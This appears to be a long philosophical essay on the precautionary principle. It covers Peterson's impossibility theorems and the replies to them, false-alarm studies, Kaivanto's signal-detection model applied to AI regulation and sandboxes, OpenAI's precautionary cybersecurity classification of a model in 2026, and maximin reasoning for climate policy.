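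Complete ignorance would protect the principle, because then nobody could make any comparison. Stefánsson grants this but thinks people are almost never that ignorant. His example is solar geoengineering, which means reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. An official may have good evidence that it would make a climate catastrophe less likely, without knowing by how much, and may also suspect that such a new measure makes some unforeseen disaster more likely. Stefánsson also notes that no one has yet formulated a plausible and precise decision rule, precautionary or otherwise, for outcomes that nobody can list. The objection limits what Peterson proved but doesn't provide a rule for the cases it sets aside.

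Another objection concerned the wording of Peterson's version of the difference rule, which counts only the single most likely way each option could end in catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem describes two ways of repairing a leaking nuclear plant. To put numbers on his example, suppose the first repair kills the team if one device explodes, which has a 10% chance. The second kills the team if any of six other devices explodes, each of which has a 4% chance, and no two can explode together. The second repair is more dangerous, at 24% against 10%, but Peterson's rule selects it because the rule compares only 4% with 10%.

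If the six explosions count as one event, the rule compares 24% with 10% and gives the right answer. Peterson replied that traditional decision theories can also depend on how people describe a problem, and Stefánsson adds that this is true even of Leonard Savage's theory, a standard version of expected utility. Boyer-Kassem still objected that the six explosions might differ in how much harm they did, and that nobody had explained which descriptions were the right ones.

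He is right that Peterson's rule is a poor general statement of precaution, but the proof does not need a general statement. Stewart's version applies only where each option has exactly one catastrophic outcome, and it counts every way that outcome could come about, so it would select the safer repair. X and Y above are options of this kind. A rule that also covered harder cases would presumably still have to apply to these simple ones, where the conflict arises.

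### Refusing the trade-off

Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is to the Archimedean condition itself. He argues that people separate catastrophic from ordinary outcomes because they think some outcomes are too bad for any benefit to make up for them. Anyone who thinks so has already rejected the condition. Peterson had described the intuition behind the principle in much the same way, and in 2017 he acknowledged that the condition is "at odds with the precautionary principle". Boyer-Kassem concludes that the theorem shows a supporter of the principle to be inconsistent only "with something she does not adhere to".

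He also has a more general worry. Outcomes may affect health, the environment or the economy, and may affect different people in different places. If it is unfair to balance an economic gain in one region against deaths in another, decision theory should not assume that the two have a common measure. Philosophers call values without such a measure incommensurable.

Peterson proposed to extend the theorem to options that people cannot compare. He suggested that if choosing one of two such options is permissible, so is choosing the other. Stewart shows that this fails on a natural view of incommensurability, on which a policy is acceptable if at least one legitimate ranking puts it first. Suppose that there are two legitimate ways of weighing health against wealth, one of which ranks three policies A, B, C from best to worst and the other C, B, A. A and C are then acceptable and B is not, although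 A is better than B on only one of the rankings.

Stewart's own theorems avoid the problem because they are about which options are acceptable, not which is better. An option can be acceptable because it is the best, because it ties with another, or because nobody can compare the two. Stewart has extended Peterson's result to incommensurable outcomes, which Boyer-Kassem had doubted anyone could do.

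This shows that incommensurability alone does not avoid the problem. Stefánsson also argues that two values can lack an exact rate of exchange and still allow some trade-offs. In his example, pleasure and freedom are each measured on a scale from 1 to 10. There may be no answer to whether a life with 4 units of pleasure and 6 of freedom is better than a life with 6 of pleasure and 4 of freedom. But a life with 10 units of pleasure and 2 of freedom might still be at least as good as one with 2 of pleasure and 3 of freedom.

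But Boyer-Kassem's main point survives, though it needs more than incommensurability. A supporter may hold that no improvement in ordinary outcomes could justify a sufficient increase in the chance of catastrophe. Stewart's condition requires that one could in at least one case, so this supporter will deny the condition. Stewart replies that denying it is a strong commitment, because it means that not even one such pair of options exists. That is true, but how strong it is depends on what counts as a sufficient increase. If only an increase of fifty percentage points counted, many people would readily deny the condition, but the difference rule would then hardly ever apply.

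### Inconsistent with what?

The difference rule does not contradict itself, because it can be satisfied by always choosing the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe and breaking ties by highest expected value. This procedure ranks X above Z and Z above Y, and never both requires and forbids the same thing. Its fault is that anyone following it would give up almost any ordinary benefit for the slightest reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

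Peterson's second theorem does not support Sunstein's charge of paralysis, because the difference rule permits X. The theorem shows that people who follow the rule must give up a belief about trade-offs. The title of Peterson's paper overstates this result. His conclusion also covers only rules for choosing between options, and he allows that the precautionary principle may still guide what people believe or how they select a decision rule.

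The conflict even helps defend the principle against the charge that it is redundant. If the fall from good to catastrophe is 50 times as large as the rise from good to excellent, expected value favors Y and the difference rule favors X. Any rule that disagrees with expected value in such a case has to break one of the assumptions from which expected value follows, so a supporter cannot answer the charge of redundancy while keeping them all. A proof that the principle breaks one of them is therefore an objection only if the critic also shows that people should keep that assumption.

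There is a good case for the Archimedean condition. The philosopher Jan Sprenger describes the view behind it, that people may to some extent trade the probability of a harm against its size, as "deeply entrenched in most accounts of rational decision making". Stefánsson finds a ban on all such trades too implausible to discuss seriously. This is not enough of an argument against people who accept such a ban, and he admits he has little hope of convincing them. But most defenders of the principle don't accept one. Steel notes that they often dismiss absolutist readings as unfair distortions.

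The theorems cause the most trouble for these moderate defenders. Steel accepts the difference rule and also wants to allow some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. He told Stefánsson that he takes the results to show which principles of standard decision theory a defender must reject. But Stefánsson's chain from X to Z to Y leaves him few to choose from. He can deny that ordinary gains make up for the added risk at every step, but then he needs a reason to stop at one step and not another. Or he can give up transitivity. Stewart suggests instead that people weigh trade-offs first and use precaution only to choose among the remaining options.

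## Are weak versions trivial, or do they do a different job?

Peterson's theorems don't apply to weak versions, because these versions only exclude an excuse for inaction and don't rank options. Critics complain instead that weak versions achieve nothing. As Steel summarizes the charge, no reasonable person would insist on complete certainty before taking precautions. People buy fire insurance without knowing that their house will burn down, and they don't need a principle that permits it.

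The charge assumes that officials and companies are reasonable in this sense, and that a weak version is meant to choose between options. Some supporters instead want it to exclude bad decision rules, guide what people believe about a risk, or settle who has to produce the evidence.

### The record of delay

The best-known evidence that people do wait too long is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Its 14 case studies cover hazards such as radiation, asbestos and the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer, and examine when scientists first gave a credible warning and what regulators then did. They found many examples of people ignoring early warnings, and even "loud and late" ones. A second volume in 2013 added 20 more case studies, according to *Early Warning*, a notice from the United Nations disaster-management programme UN-SPIDER. The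 European Environment Agency suggests that people delay because prevention usually costs identifiable people money straight away, whereas the costs of doing nothing come later and are harder to assign to anyone.

This record is weaker evidence than it may seem. The editors looked for cases that had gone wrong, so we can't tell from the volumes how often regulators wait too long. In some cases nobody could have foreseen the harm, so no rule about evidence would have helped. People can also ignore a warning for reasons unrelated to scientific uncertainty.

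Leaked documents provide more direct evidence that doubt itself causes delay. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, refer to documents showing that some companies recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to call on if anyone linked their products to a hazard. They conclude that some industry groups create doubt deliberately. Companies would hardly pay for doubt unless they expected it to hold up regulation. Because some people profit from acting as if the weak version were false, it is not a truism.

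### Counting false alarms

If officials stopped accepting uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, they would presumably act on some dangers that didn't exist. The first European volume contained no such cases, although its editors had asked industry representatives for examples. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched more widely and found 88 alleged false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists later had "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the danger did not exist.

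About a third of the 88 supposed false alarms turned out to be real dangers. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for instance, but a US government programme found that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests. For another third, the evidence was still unsettled. For most of the rest, regulators had never acted, critics had looked at only one of a hazard's dangers, or the precaution would have created a risk of its own. Only four false alarms remained: a feared corn disease, saccharin, food irradiation and swine flu.

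Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false alarms are not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle. Their count of four false alarms in 88 cases is too weak to support this. Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that the study classed many unproven dangers as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, there would be more than thirty false alarms. The 88 cases are also a list of complaints, not a sample of precautions, so the proportion of false alarms among them doesn't measure how often precautions are mistaken.

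Acting on a false alarm is also not always a bad decision. In 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, some died as a result, and the epidemic never came. But the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. Leaving side effects aside, if vaccination would have prevented a loss as large as the one in 1957, the money was well spent if the chance of an epidemic was above about 2%. For a loss as large as the one in 1968, the chance had to be above about 3.5%.

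Likewise, a regulator who refuses every pesticide with a 3% chance of poisoning the groundwater, as in the earlier example, will turn away 97 harmless ones for every three harmful ones, and expected value still supports each refusal. The record of delay therefore rebuts the charge that the weak version is a truism, but not the charge that it is redundant.

### Ruling out rules that stall

Steel gives the weak version a different job. He reads the core of the Rio Declaration as a "meta-precautionary principle", which excludes decision rules that uncertainty can paralyse. He calls it "meta" because it restricts the rules that people may use to set a limit for arsenic, for example, but doesn't settle whether that limit should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion.

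The constraint also applies to the rest of Steel's account. Regulators should not adopt a version of the precautionary principle whose knowledge condition is so strict that doubt always prevents it from applying. Nor should they compare the costs of different precautions in such detail that the comparison never ends. (The precaution itself has to meet further requirements, which Steel calls consistency and efficiency.)

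Whether expected value already satisfies this constraint depends on what people do when a probability is missing. A regulator who calculates only with well-supported probabilities can be stuck for years, so the constraint rules out that policy. A regulator who fills every gap with a best guess, or treats the outcomes as equally likely, always reaches a decision. That satisfies the constraint however poor the guess is, as would tossing a coin.

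Steel's constraint would therefore change what some agencies do, which is enough to give it substance as a rule for institutions. But it never requires a regulator who already has a probability to depart from expected value, and it provides no alternative to expected value for a regulator who has no probability. Steel leaves that task to the other parts of his theory.

### Two errors and a cut-off

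In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, a working paper on AI regulation, the economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) makes the relation between the weak version and expected value more exact. Industry groups in Europe have promoted an "innovation principle", under which regulators should fully assess how their rules affect innovation, and some supporters want it to replace the precautionary principle. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible because both follow from a single calculation taken from signal detection theory, which studies how strong a signal should be before someone acts on it.

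A regulator can make two kinds of error, stopping a harmless product or allowing a harmful one. Suppose a test gives each product a score. Harmful products score higher on average, but the scores overlap, so the regulator has to choose a cut-off and stop every product that scores above it. A lower cut-off misses fewer dangers and causes more false alarms. The best cut-off depends on the ratio of the expected costs of the two errors:

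R = (chance the product is harmless × cost of wrongly stopping it) ÷ (chance it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing it).

In the pesticide example, wrongly refusing a licence forgoes $10 million and wrongly granting one loses $500 million. At a 3% chance of harm, R is (0.97 × 10) ÷ (0.03 × 500) = 9.7 ÷ 15, or about 0.65. Suppose also that harmless pesticides score 0 on average and harmful ones score d, with the same bell-shaped spread of one unit around each average. Kaivanto's formula for the cut-off with the lowest expected cost then becomes

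x* = (ln R) ÷ d + d ÷ 2.

If d is 1, the cut-off is −0.44 + 0.5 = 0.06. The regulator refuses any pesticide that scores higher, including nearly half of the harmless ones.

The cut-off falls as R gets smaller, until practically any score would exceed it. Waiting for the test is then pointless, and the regulator should refuse at once. Kaivanto identifies this extreme with the weak precautionary principle, which forbids postponing measures for lack of certainty. When R is so large that practically no score would exceed the cut-off, the regulator should allow the product at once, as the weak innovation principle recommends. Between these extremes, the regulator should wait and monitor.

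The boundaries depend on how much the test can reveal. The following table applies the model to the pesticide, assuming that the regulator skips the test only if the result would have at most a 1% chance of changing the decision, both for a harmful pesticide and for a harmless one.

| How well the test separates harmful from harmless | Allow at once if the chance of harm is | Wait for the test if it is | Refuse at once if it is |
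|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately (d = 1) | below 0.12% | 0.12% to 25% | above 25% |
| Barely (d = 0.1) | below 1.6% | 1.6% to 2.5% | above 2.5% |
| Not at all (d = 0) | below 1.96% | never | above 1.96% |

The 1.96% in the last row is 10/510, the break-even probability from the original example. When tests can't distinguish harmful products from harmless ones, Kaivanto's weak precautionary principle becomes the ordinary expected-value calculation.

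The model also avoids Sunstein's paralysis. Any harm the precaution causes, such as driving people to worse wells in the arsenic case, adds to the loss from stopping the product, which raises R and makes an immediate refusal harder to justify. The regulator never has to forbid both options, because the model weighs the harms of one against the harms of the other.

### What is left for the weak version to do?

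Kaivanto's regulator minimizes expected cost throughout, so the weak version always leads to the same choice as expected value and is redundant by the standard set out at the start. Kaivanto accepts something close to this. He writes that precautionary principles would be unnecessary if all scientists and policymakers updated their probabilities on the evidence and then weighed them against the costs of error.

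He thinks there is a need because scientists don't work this way. In many fields they report an effect only if chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time, whatever the consequences of being wrong. Kaivanto calls the precautionary principle a "patch" for the mismatch between this convention and the needs of policy.

The pesticide example shows how much the mismatch can cost. With d at 1, the 5% convention puts the cut-off at about 1.64, which only 26% of harmful pesticides exceed. At a 3% chance of harm, the expected cost of errors is then

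0.05 × 9.7 + 0.74 × 15 ≈ 11.6,

in millions of dollars. Kaivanto's cut-off of 0.06 reduces it to about 7.2. Refusing the pesticide without any test would cost 9.7, so a regulator who waits for a statistically significant result does worse than one who never tests at all.

Telling such a regulator that lack of proof is no excuse could therefore improve the decision considerably, even though an expected-value calculation would have supported the same change. The weak version is redundant for someone who already weighs the two errors properly, but it can correct someone who doesn't. The correction is rough because it doesn't specify the new cut-off.

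### Why general-purpose AI is harder

Kaivanto applies the model to regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016, and a later count found 142 active around the world. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. A sandbox limits how many people a product can reach, and so limits the damage if the regulator was wrong to allow it. This keeps R in the middle range, where waiting makes sense, while the firm and the regulator learn more about the risks.

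The approach works best when everyone knows what the product is for. Since 2024 Britain's medicines regulator has run a sandbox for AI medical devices meant for the National Health Service. The regulator can list the ways such a device might fail patients and estimate how much harm each failure would do.

Nobody can draw up such a list for a general-purpose model, because people can use it for almost anything, careless users may misuse it by accident, and malicious ones may combine it with other tools. Some models also run on users' own computers and spread easily across borders. Kaivanto concludes that we can't fully identify the costs of error, so his model can justify sandboxes for specific applications of general-purpose models but not for the models themselves. If sandboxes for the models themselves do work, another theory has to justify them.

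Where R has no value, there is no expected-value verdict, so the weak version can't be faulted for duplicating one. But it doesn't give a verdict of its own either, so the objection becomes that it is indeterminate.

Kaivanto may concede too much here. He insists that costs of error always belong to a specific intervention, and some interventions on general-purpose models are specific. A regulator could estimate the costs of error for a single restriction, such as requiring a model to refuse to help with hacking. The estimate would be rough and would leave out every other danger, but it wouldn't require a list of everything the model might do.

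People could still disagree about the estimate. Kaivanto points out that if the public doesn't trust the science, it is in the situation shown in the last row of the table, where waiting is never best. Small disagreements about how bad each kind of error would be would then be enough for one group to demand a ban and another to demand no restrictions.

### A rule for beliefs

The mismatch that Kaivanto describes begins with how scientists report evidence, and some authors would apply the precautionary principle at that stage. Peterson is one of them, even though he rejects every version used to choose between options. His 2007 paper, *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, discusses a London drug trial in March 2006 in which six healthy volunteers received the antibody TGN1412 at almost the same time and all became critically ill. He argues that, as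 a decision rule, the principle would have prohibited this trial and most others, because researchers can't discover all of a drug's effects without giving it to people. As a rule for beliefs, it would have required the researchers to consider the drug dangerous until they had sound evidence that it was safe. They could still have held the trial, but would have had good reason not to dose everyone at once.

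Peterson's main argument is that mistakes have different consequences in science and in risk assessment. Scientists avoid false alarms because they build on each other's results, so one false belief leads to others. A risk assessor who wrongly believes that a substance is safe might cause a disaster, which a false alarm seldom does.

The argument relies on the same comparison of errors as Kaivanto's ratio, so it again faces the charge of redundancy. Suppose the evidence supports a 1% chance that the pesticide is harmful, and a cautious assessor reports 3%. The regulator then refuses a licence that it would have granted on expected value using the 1% figure. The result would have been the same if the assessor had reported 1% and the regulator had counted the damage as about three times as bad. That would also have been more open, because people could see the value judgment and dispute it.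 If the assessor reports 3% and the regulator also adjusts the damage, the same caution is counted twice, as Manson warned.

The belief version does better where nobody weighs the errors later. If an agency automatically restricts whatever its scientists classify as hazardous, a more cautious standard for classification changes what gets restricted. Steel cites a long-standing argument that choosing such a standard always involves judging which errors are worse. Critics of that argument commonly reply that it confuses accepting a hypothesis with acting on it, but in this kind of agency, accepting that something is hazardous leads directly to restricting it.

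Peterson also thinks that precaution requires attention to all expert views, not only the most influential ones. His rule lets policymakers believe a claim if at least some experts believe it. In *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Elkin (2021) objects that this still allows them to side with the influential experts. In his example, one medical expert thinks a treatment has a 30% chance of reducing symptoms, and an equally competent one puts the chance at 90%. The average of 60% hides how far apart they are, which is why Peterson doesn't want to combine their probabilities. Elkin would keep both figures. Keeping both would take the principle beyond ordinary expected value, which needs a single probability, but Elkin doesn't develop a rule for choosing between options.

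### How much evidence is enough?

Any version with a knowledge condition has to specify how strong the evidence must be. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, argue that defenders have no good way of doing this. Suppose there is some evidence that an experimental nuclear reactor will melt down. A fixed standard would require the same strength of evidence whether the meltdown would kill ten people or ten billion, though weaker evidence should surely be enough to justify precautions in the second case.

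The natural alternative is a sliding standard, which requires less evidence as the harm gets worse. Carter and Peterson object that people disagree about how bad a harm is. Developers may rate it much lower than environmental groups do, so the principle needs a further rule about whose rating counts. They argue that giving all ratings equal weight won't help, because the two sides are so entrenched that the average rating, and therefore the evidence required, will hardly change from one case to the next.

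The philosopher Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen replies that every decision rule that weighs harms has this problem, and that ordinary politics deals with it. Carter and Peterson answer that the problem they raise arises in formulating the principle, before anyone applies it. Steglich-Petersen seems to have the better case. Calculating expected value also requires rating the harm, and even a committed developer would rate ten billion deaths worse than ten.

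Another problem with a sliding standard is that expected value already supplies one. If the benefit of the reactor is worth one life, the break-even probability is 1 in 11 when ten people might die, and about 1 in 10 billion when ten billion might. A defender who adopts this scale has a plausible knowledge condition, but the principle becomes redundant. To be distinctive, the standard would have to vary with the stakes at a different rate, and the defender would have to explain why.

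Carter and Peterson's other puzzle concerns risks so unlikely that regulators should ignore them. Suppose scientists put the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion but are only half sure of this estimate. Multiplying these gives one in two billion, so their doubt makes the substance look safer, which is the opposite of precaution. Steglich-Petersen proposes multiplying the scientists' confidence by the probability that the substance is safe instead, so that doubt makes it look less safe. He justifies this by appealing to the reversed burden of proof in texts like the Wingspread Statement. Carter and Peterson reply that a burden of proof determines who must supply the information, not how to combine it.

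They are right about that, but the usual way to combine such figures is to ask how high the risk would be if the estimate were wrong, not to do either multiplication. If the risk would then be one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in two thousand, which is far from negligible. Under deep uncertainty, though, perhaps nobody can justify the figure of one in a thousand.

### The burden of proof

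A reversed burden of proof would still determine what to do in that situation. The legal scholar Noah Sachs defends one in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). Where a product poses a serious threat, the law would restrict it by default, and the developer would have to show that the restriction was unnecessary. Drug companies already work under a rule like this, since they can't sell a new drug until they satisfy regulators that it is safe. The same threat triggers the restriction as in a strong version, but here evidence can lift it.

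Peterson rejects the reversed burden of proof. He thinks that whoever makes a claim should support it, and that people who already believe genetically modified food is safe shouldn't have to change their minds without a reason. This objection applies to a rule about beliefs, but a legal default doesn't require anyone to believe anything, just as jurors can acquit a defendant without being convinced he is innocent.

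A more serious worry is that the default only reflects how harmful each kind of error would be. The National Academies describe a rule that Talbot Page derived from such a comparison, which treats a substance as hazardous if there is "at least a reasonable doubt" of its safety, partly because missing an environmental hazard usually harms society much more than regulating a safe substance. The rule suits food colourings, which people can easily give up. Someone maximizing expected value would accept the rule in such cases and reject it where the product was hard to replace.

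But a default also affects what people find out. A company that may sell its product until somebody proves harm has little reason to look for harm, while one that must show safety before selling has good reason to pay for tests. Under the second rule the regulator decides on better evidence, so the default can change the outcome even if the harm from each kind of error stays the same. Someone designing the law to maximize expected value might well choose the same default for that reason.

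OpenAI's handling of hacking risks in 2026 is an example of such a default, though the company imposed it on itself. Its Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are, and "Critical" is the level above "High". In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified the model as Critical, and two days later it began a limited release.

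A weak version would only have barred OpenAI from using uncertainty about Astra's abilities as a reason to omit safeguards. OpenAI went further and applied stricter controls because it couldn't rule out the higher level. This clearly changed the outcome compared with waiting for proof, since the controls came 25 days before the classification.

Whether the default differed from expected value depends on what "cannot rule out" means. Suppose restricting a model unnecessarily does one unit of harm and leaving a Critical model unrestricted does 200. The break-even probability is then 1/201, or about 0.5%. If OpenAI would consider Critical ruled out exactly when its probability was below that level, the default and expected value would always recommend the same action, and the default would only reflect how harmful each error is. If OpenAI would still restrict a model at a probability of 0.1%,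 the recommendations would differ. And if nobody could justify any figure for the probability, the default would still recommend an action while expected value would not, which is enough to give the default substance.

The default was easy to accept because the remedy was mild. OpenAI restricted how people could work on and use Astra, but it still released both models. If the remedy had been a ban until somebody proved the models safe, companies would have lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their own software before attackers did. That loss might itself have been a serious threat, and Sunstein's objection would have applied again.

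## Does limiting worst-case reasoning to special cases escape the dilemma?

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle around cases where, as with OpenAI's restrictions, the losses from a precaution are small compared with the disaster it guards against. The principle applies maximin only under conditions that exclude maximin's absurd results. The conditions would not hold for a regulator who gave up $10 million to avoid an expected loss of fifty cents, because $10 million is a lot to lose and the regulator knows the danger is remote.

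### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's rule

Gardiner took most of the conditions from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know what position they would occupy in their society. He thought that they would follow maximin and make sure that even the worst position was acceptable. But he did not recommend maximin in general. As Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out his view, maximin suits situations with three features:

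1. The people choosing cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are extremely unsure of them.
2. They care very little, if at all, about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls called maximin a "rule of thumb" and thought the case for it was strongest when all three features were present to the highest degree. Gardiner's principle requires precaution when these features are present and the possible outcomes are also "realistic". Only credible threats count, so Manson's vengeful god cannot trigger the principle. Other writers make the same demand, which Hopster notes is called the "anti-paranoia requirement" by Henry Shue, a philosopher who writes on climate change.

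Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two options. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should surely take the second, as maximin recommends. Sunstein points out that the first might be better if it paid out 99.99999% of the time and the second almost always led to the slap, but then the chooser would know the probabilities, so Rawls's first condition would fail. If the first option's prize were $10 million, his second condition would fail, and the choice would no longer be obvious.

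These restrictions answer the charge of incoherence. As Steel states Gardiner's rule, it applies only when the precaution is certain to avoid catastrophe and every alternative might lead to one, so it cannot forbid both the precaution and the activity. It does not apply to the arsenic case, where every limit on arsenic might kill people. Peterson's second theorem does not undermine the rule either, because the theorem concerns trade-offs between ordinary gains and catastrophe, and the rule applies only where people care little about those gains.

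### Precautions that might be catastrophic

Lauren Hartzell-Nichols develops this approach for climate policy in *A Climate of Risk* (2017). She thinks people should formulate several precautionary principles, each for a narrow range of threats, instead of looking for a single one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the eight conditions of her Catastrophic Precautionary Principle define a catastrophe, set out what people must know before they act, and specify which precautions are appropriate. In a separate framework, officials assess how likely the harm is under different scenarios, compare the available precautions, and name who should carry them out. They can therefore use whatever they know about likelihoods, whereas Gardiner's rule is designed for cases where they know almost nothing.

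She also excludes precautions that are themselves too dangerous. In *Precaution and Solar Radiation Management*, Hartzell-Nichols (2012) argues that solar geoengineering cannot be an appropriate precaution against a climate catastrophe if it threatens another catastrophe. This stops the principle from requiring and forbidding the same measure, but it could exclude the safest option. Suppose geoengineering would cut the chance of a climate catastrophe from 10% to 2% but carry a 1% chance of causing an equally bad disaster. The total chance of catastrophe would fall to at most 3%, yet geoengineering would not count as an appropriate precaution.

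Steel has a different worry about having many principles, which is whether anything makes them all precautionary. A good answer would amount to a general principle. If there is no good answer, "precautionary principle" is an empty label, and treaties that require states to follow it give them no guidance. This is a serious problem for anyone interpreting the treaties, but it matters less for climate policy, since a rule against catastrophic risks could be sound whatever people call it.

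### Only the easy cases?

Sunstein and Steel accept that Gardiner's rule is coherent but object that it covers only easy cases. Sunstein writes that if people could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar, of course they should pay. Steel adds that decision rules that often conflict elsewhere agree in such cases.

An example with numbers shows what he means. Suppose that a precaution yields 95 for certain, while an activity yields 100 if it is safe and −1,000,000 if it ends in catastrophe. Maximin selects the precaution. Expected value also selects it if the probability of catastrophe, p, is high enough that

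100(1 − p) − 1,000,000p < 95.

This holds whenever p is above 5/1,000,100, or about 5 in a million. Minimax regret also favors the precaution. If the activity would have been safe, the precaution falls short of the best available result by 5, which is the most it can fall short. The activity can fall short by 1,000,095.

Now suppose that the precaution yields 0 instead of 95.

| | Precaution yields 95 | Precaution yields 0 |
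|---|---|---|
| Largest regret from the precaution | 5 | 100 |
| Largest regret from the activity | 1,000,095 | 1,000,000 |
| Break-even probability | About 5 in a million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Does the precaution cost little? | Yes | No |

Maximin and minimax regret still select the precaution, but the break-even probability is now 20 times as high. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 in 100,000, the activity has an expected value of about 80. Expected value then favors a precaution that yields 95 but not one that yields 0, while maximin favors both. A defender who wants the principle to differ from expected value needs cases like the one where the precaution yields 0. But Gardiner's rule does not apply there, because taking the precaution means giving up everything the activity would have yielded without a catastrophe.

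A defender could drop the condition about gains and follow maximin anyway. Sunstein thinks the principle would have to do this to matter in real disputes, where precautions are usually costly, and that the case for doing so is far from obvious. Steel points out that the easy cases don't even show which rule to extend, since two people who agreed about all of them could still disagree about others. Suppose the precaution yields 0, while the activity yields 2,000,000 if it proves safe and −1,000,000 if it proves harmful. Maximin still favors the precaution. Minimax regret favors the activity, because the precaution could fall short by 2,000,000 and the activity by only 1,000,000.

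### Can agreement justify the rule?

Defenders of Gardiner's principle can reply that agreement between the rules is a strength. Nobody has settled how to choose under deep uncertainty, and a regulator who cannot wait for the answer has good reason to take a precaution that all the leading rules recommend. This is a sound argument for the precaution, but it supports minimax regret as much as it supports Gardiner's principle.

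Bognar (2011), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, compares Gardiner's principle with a utilitarian rule that treats the outcomes as equally likely and maximizes expected value. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that Gardiner's principle is unnecessary because the utilitarian rule gives the same verdict wherever the principle applies and also covers other cases. In the first version of the example, the utilitarian rule gives the activity an expected value of −499,950 and selects the precaution.

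Sunstein, like Hansson, rejects the assumption of equal probabilities, which he considers arbitrary. The objection has less force here because any probability of catastrophe above 5 in a million leads to the same choice. Dividing the safe outcome into many outcomes, each given the same probability as the catastrophe, could change the result, but it would take about 200,000 of them. Bognar's argument is therefore strong in exactly the cases that Gardiner's principle covers.

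Gardiner also argues that his principle fits cases where people already think precaution is justified, such as buying insurance. This example gives him little support, because insurance is a standard case of known probabilities, and expected value can also explain why people buy it. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes the fit more generally. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation that together match people's intuitions better than his principle does, and argues that nobody can rank these practices as weaker or stronger than each other.

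### Does climate policy meet the conditions?

A better reply to the charge of triviality is that the rule covers at least one important and disputed case. Gardiner (2004) argues in *Ethics and Global Climate Change* that climate change meets the conditions. Some of the predicted effects are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probability of abrupt changes in the climate. He also thinks the cost is manageable, since stabilizing emissions was commonly estimated to cost about 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling had pointed out that if Americans would otherwise double their income per head by 2060, a permanent loss of 2% would delay this only until 2062. Even Bjørn Lomborg, who opposed radical cuts in emissions, accepted the 2% figure and denied that it would "send us to the poorhouse".

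Gardiner concludes that people might be said to care little about the gains from avoiding this cost, "at least relative to the possibly catastrophic costs". In the example above, 100 is also tiny relative to 1,000,000, so with this qualification Gardiner's rule would apply even when the precaution yields 0, and would disagree with expected value over a wider range of probabilities. But the size of the catastrophe alone doesn't make 100 worth giving up. Expected value supports that sacrifice only if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000, and the rule is supposed to work without such probabilities.

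Rawls's own wording avoids this problem, because people who hardly care about a gain don't need to know the odds before giving it up. But it is much harder to believe that people care so little about 2% of world production. The economist Jonathan Aldred has suggested another reading, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which people care little about the gains when the catastrophe is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. This would extend the rule to costly precautions, but only for people who already refuse to trade catastrophic risks against ordinary benefits.

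Sunstein denies that climate change meets the condition about gains. He thinks that following maximin would require enormous spending straight away, and that higher energy prices would probably increase unemployment and poverty. (He also thinks that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing extraordinary benefits.)

Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, doubt that the rule suits climate policy. Rawls could stipulate two well-defined options, but nobody knows in enough detail what a carbon-free global energy system would look like or how to build one in time. Climate policy also has no single decision maker. A government that imposes unpopular measures may lose power to one that abandons climate policy, and strict rules in one country may drive polluting industries to another. Steigleder and colleagues conclude that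 writers on climate ethics should stop relying on a precautionary principle of this kind if they want to help avert a catastrophe.

These difficulties show that cutting emissions might fail, not that it costs too much, and possible failure is a serious problem for a rule based on maximin. Suppose the precaution in the example yields 95 but only halves the chance of catastrophe. The worst outcome is then −1,000,000 with or without the precaution, so maximin ranks the two options equally. If people broke the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, they would choose the activity, which yields 100 instead of 95. Yet the precaution has the higher expected value whenever the original chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 100,000. Maximin does not count a lower chance of catastrophe as an improvement, which a rule for real climate policy has to do.

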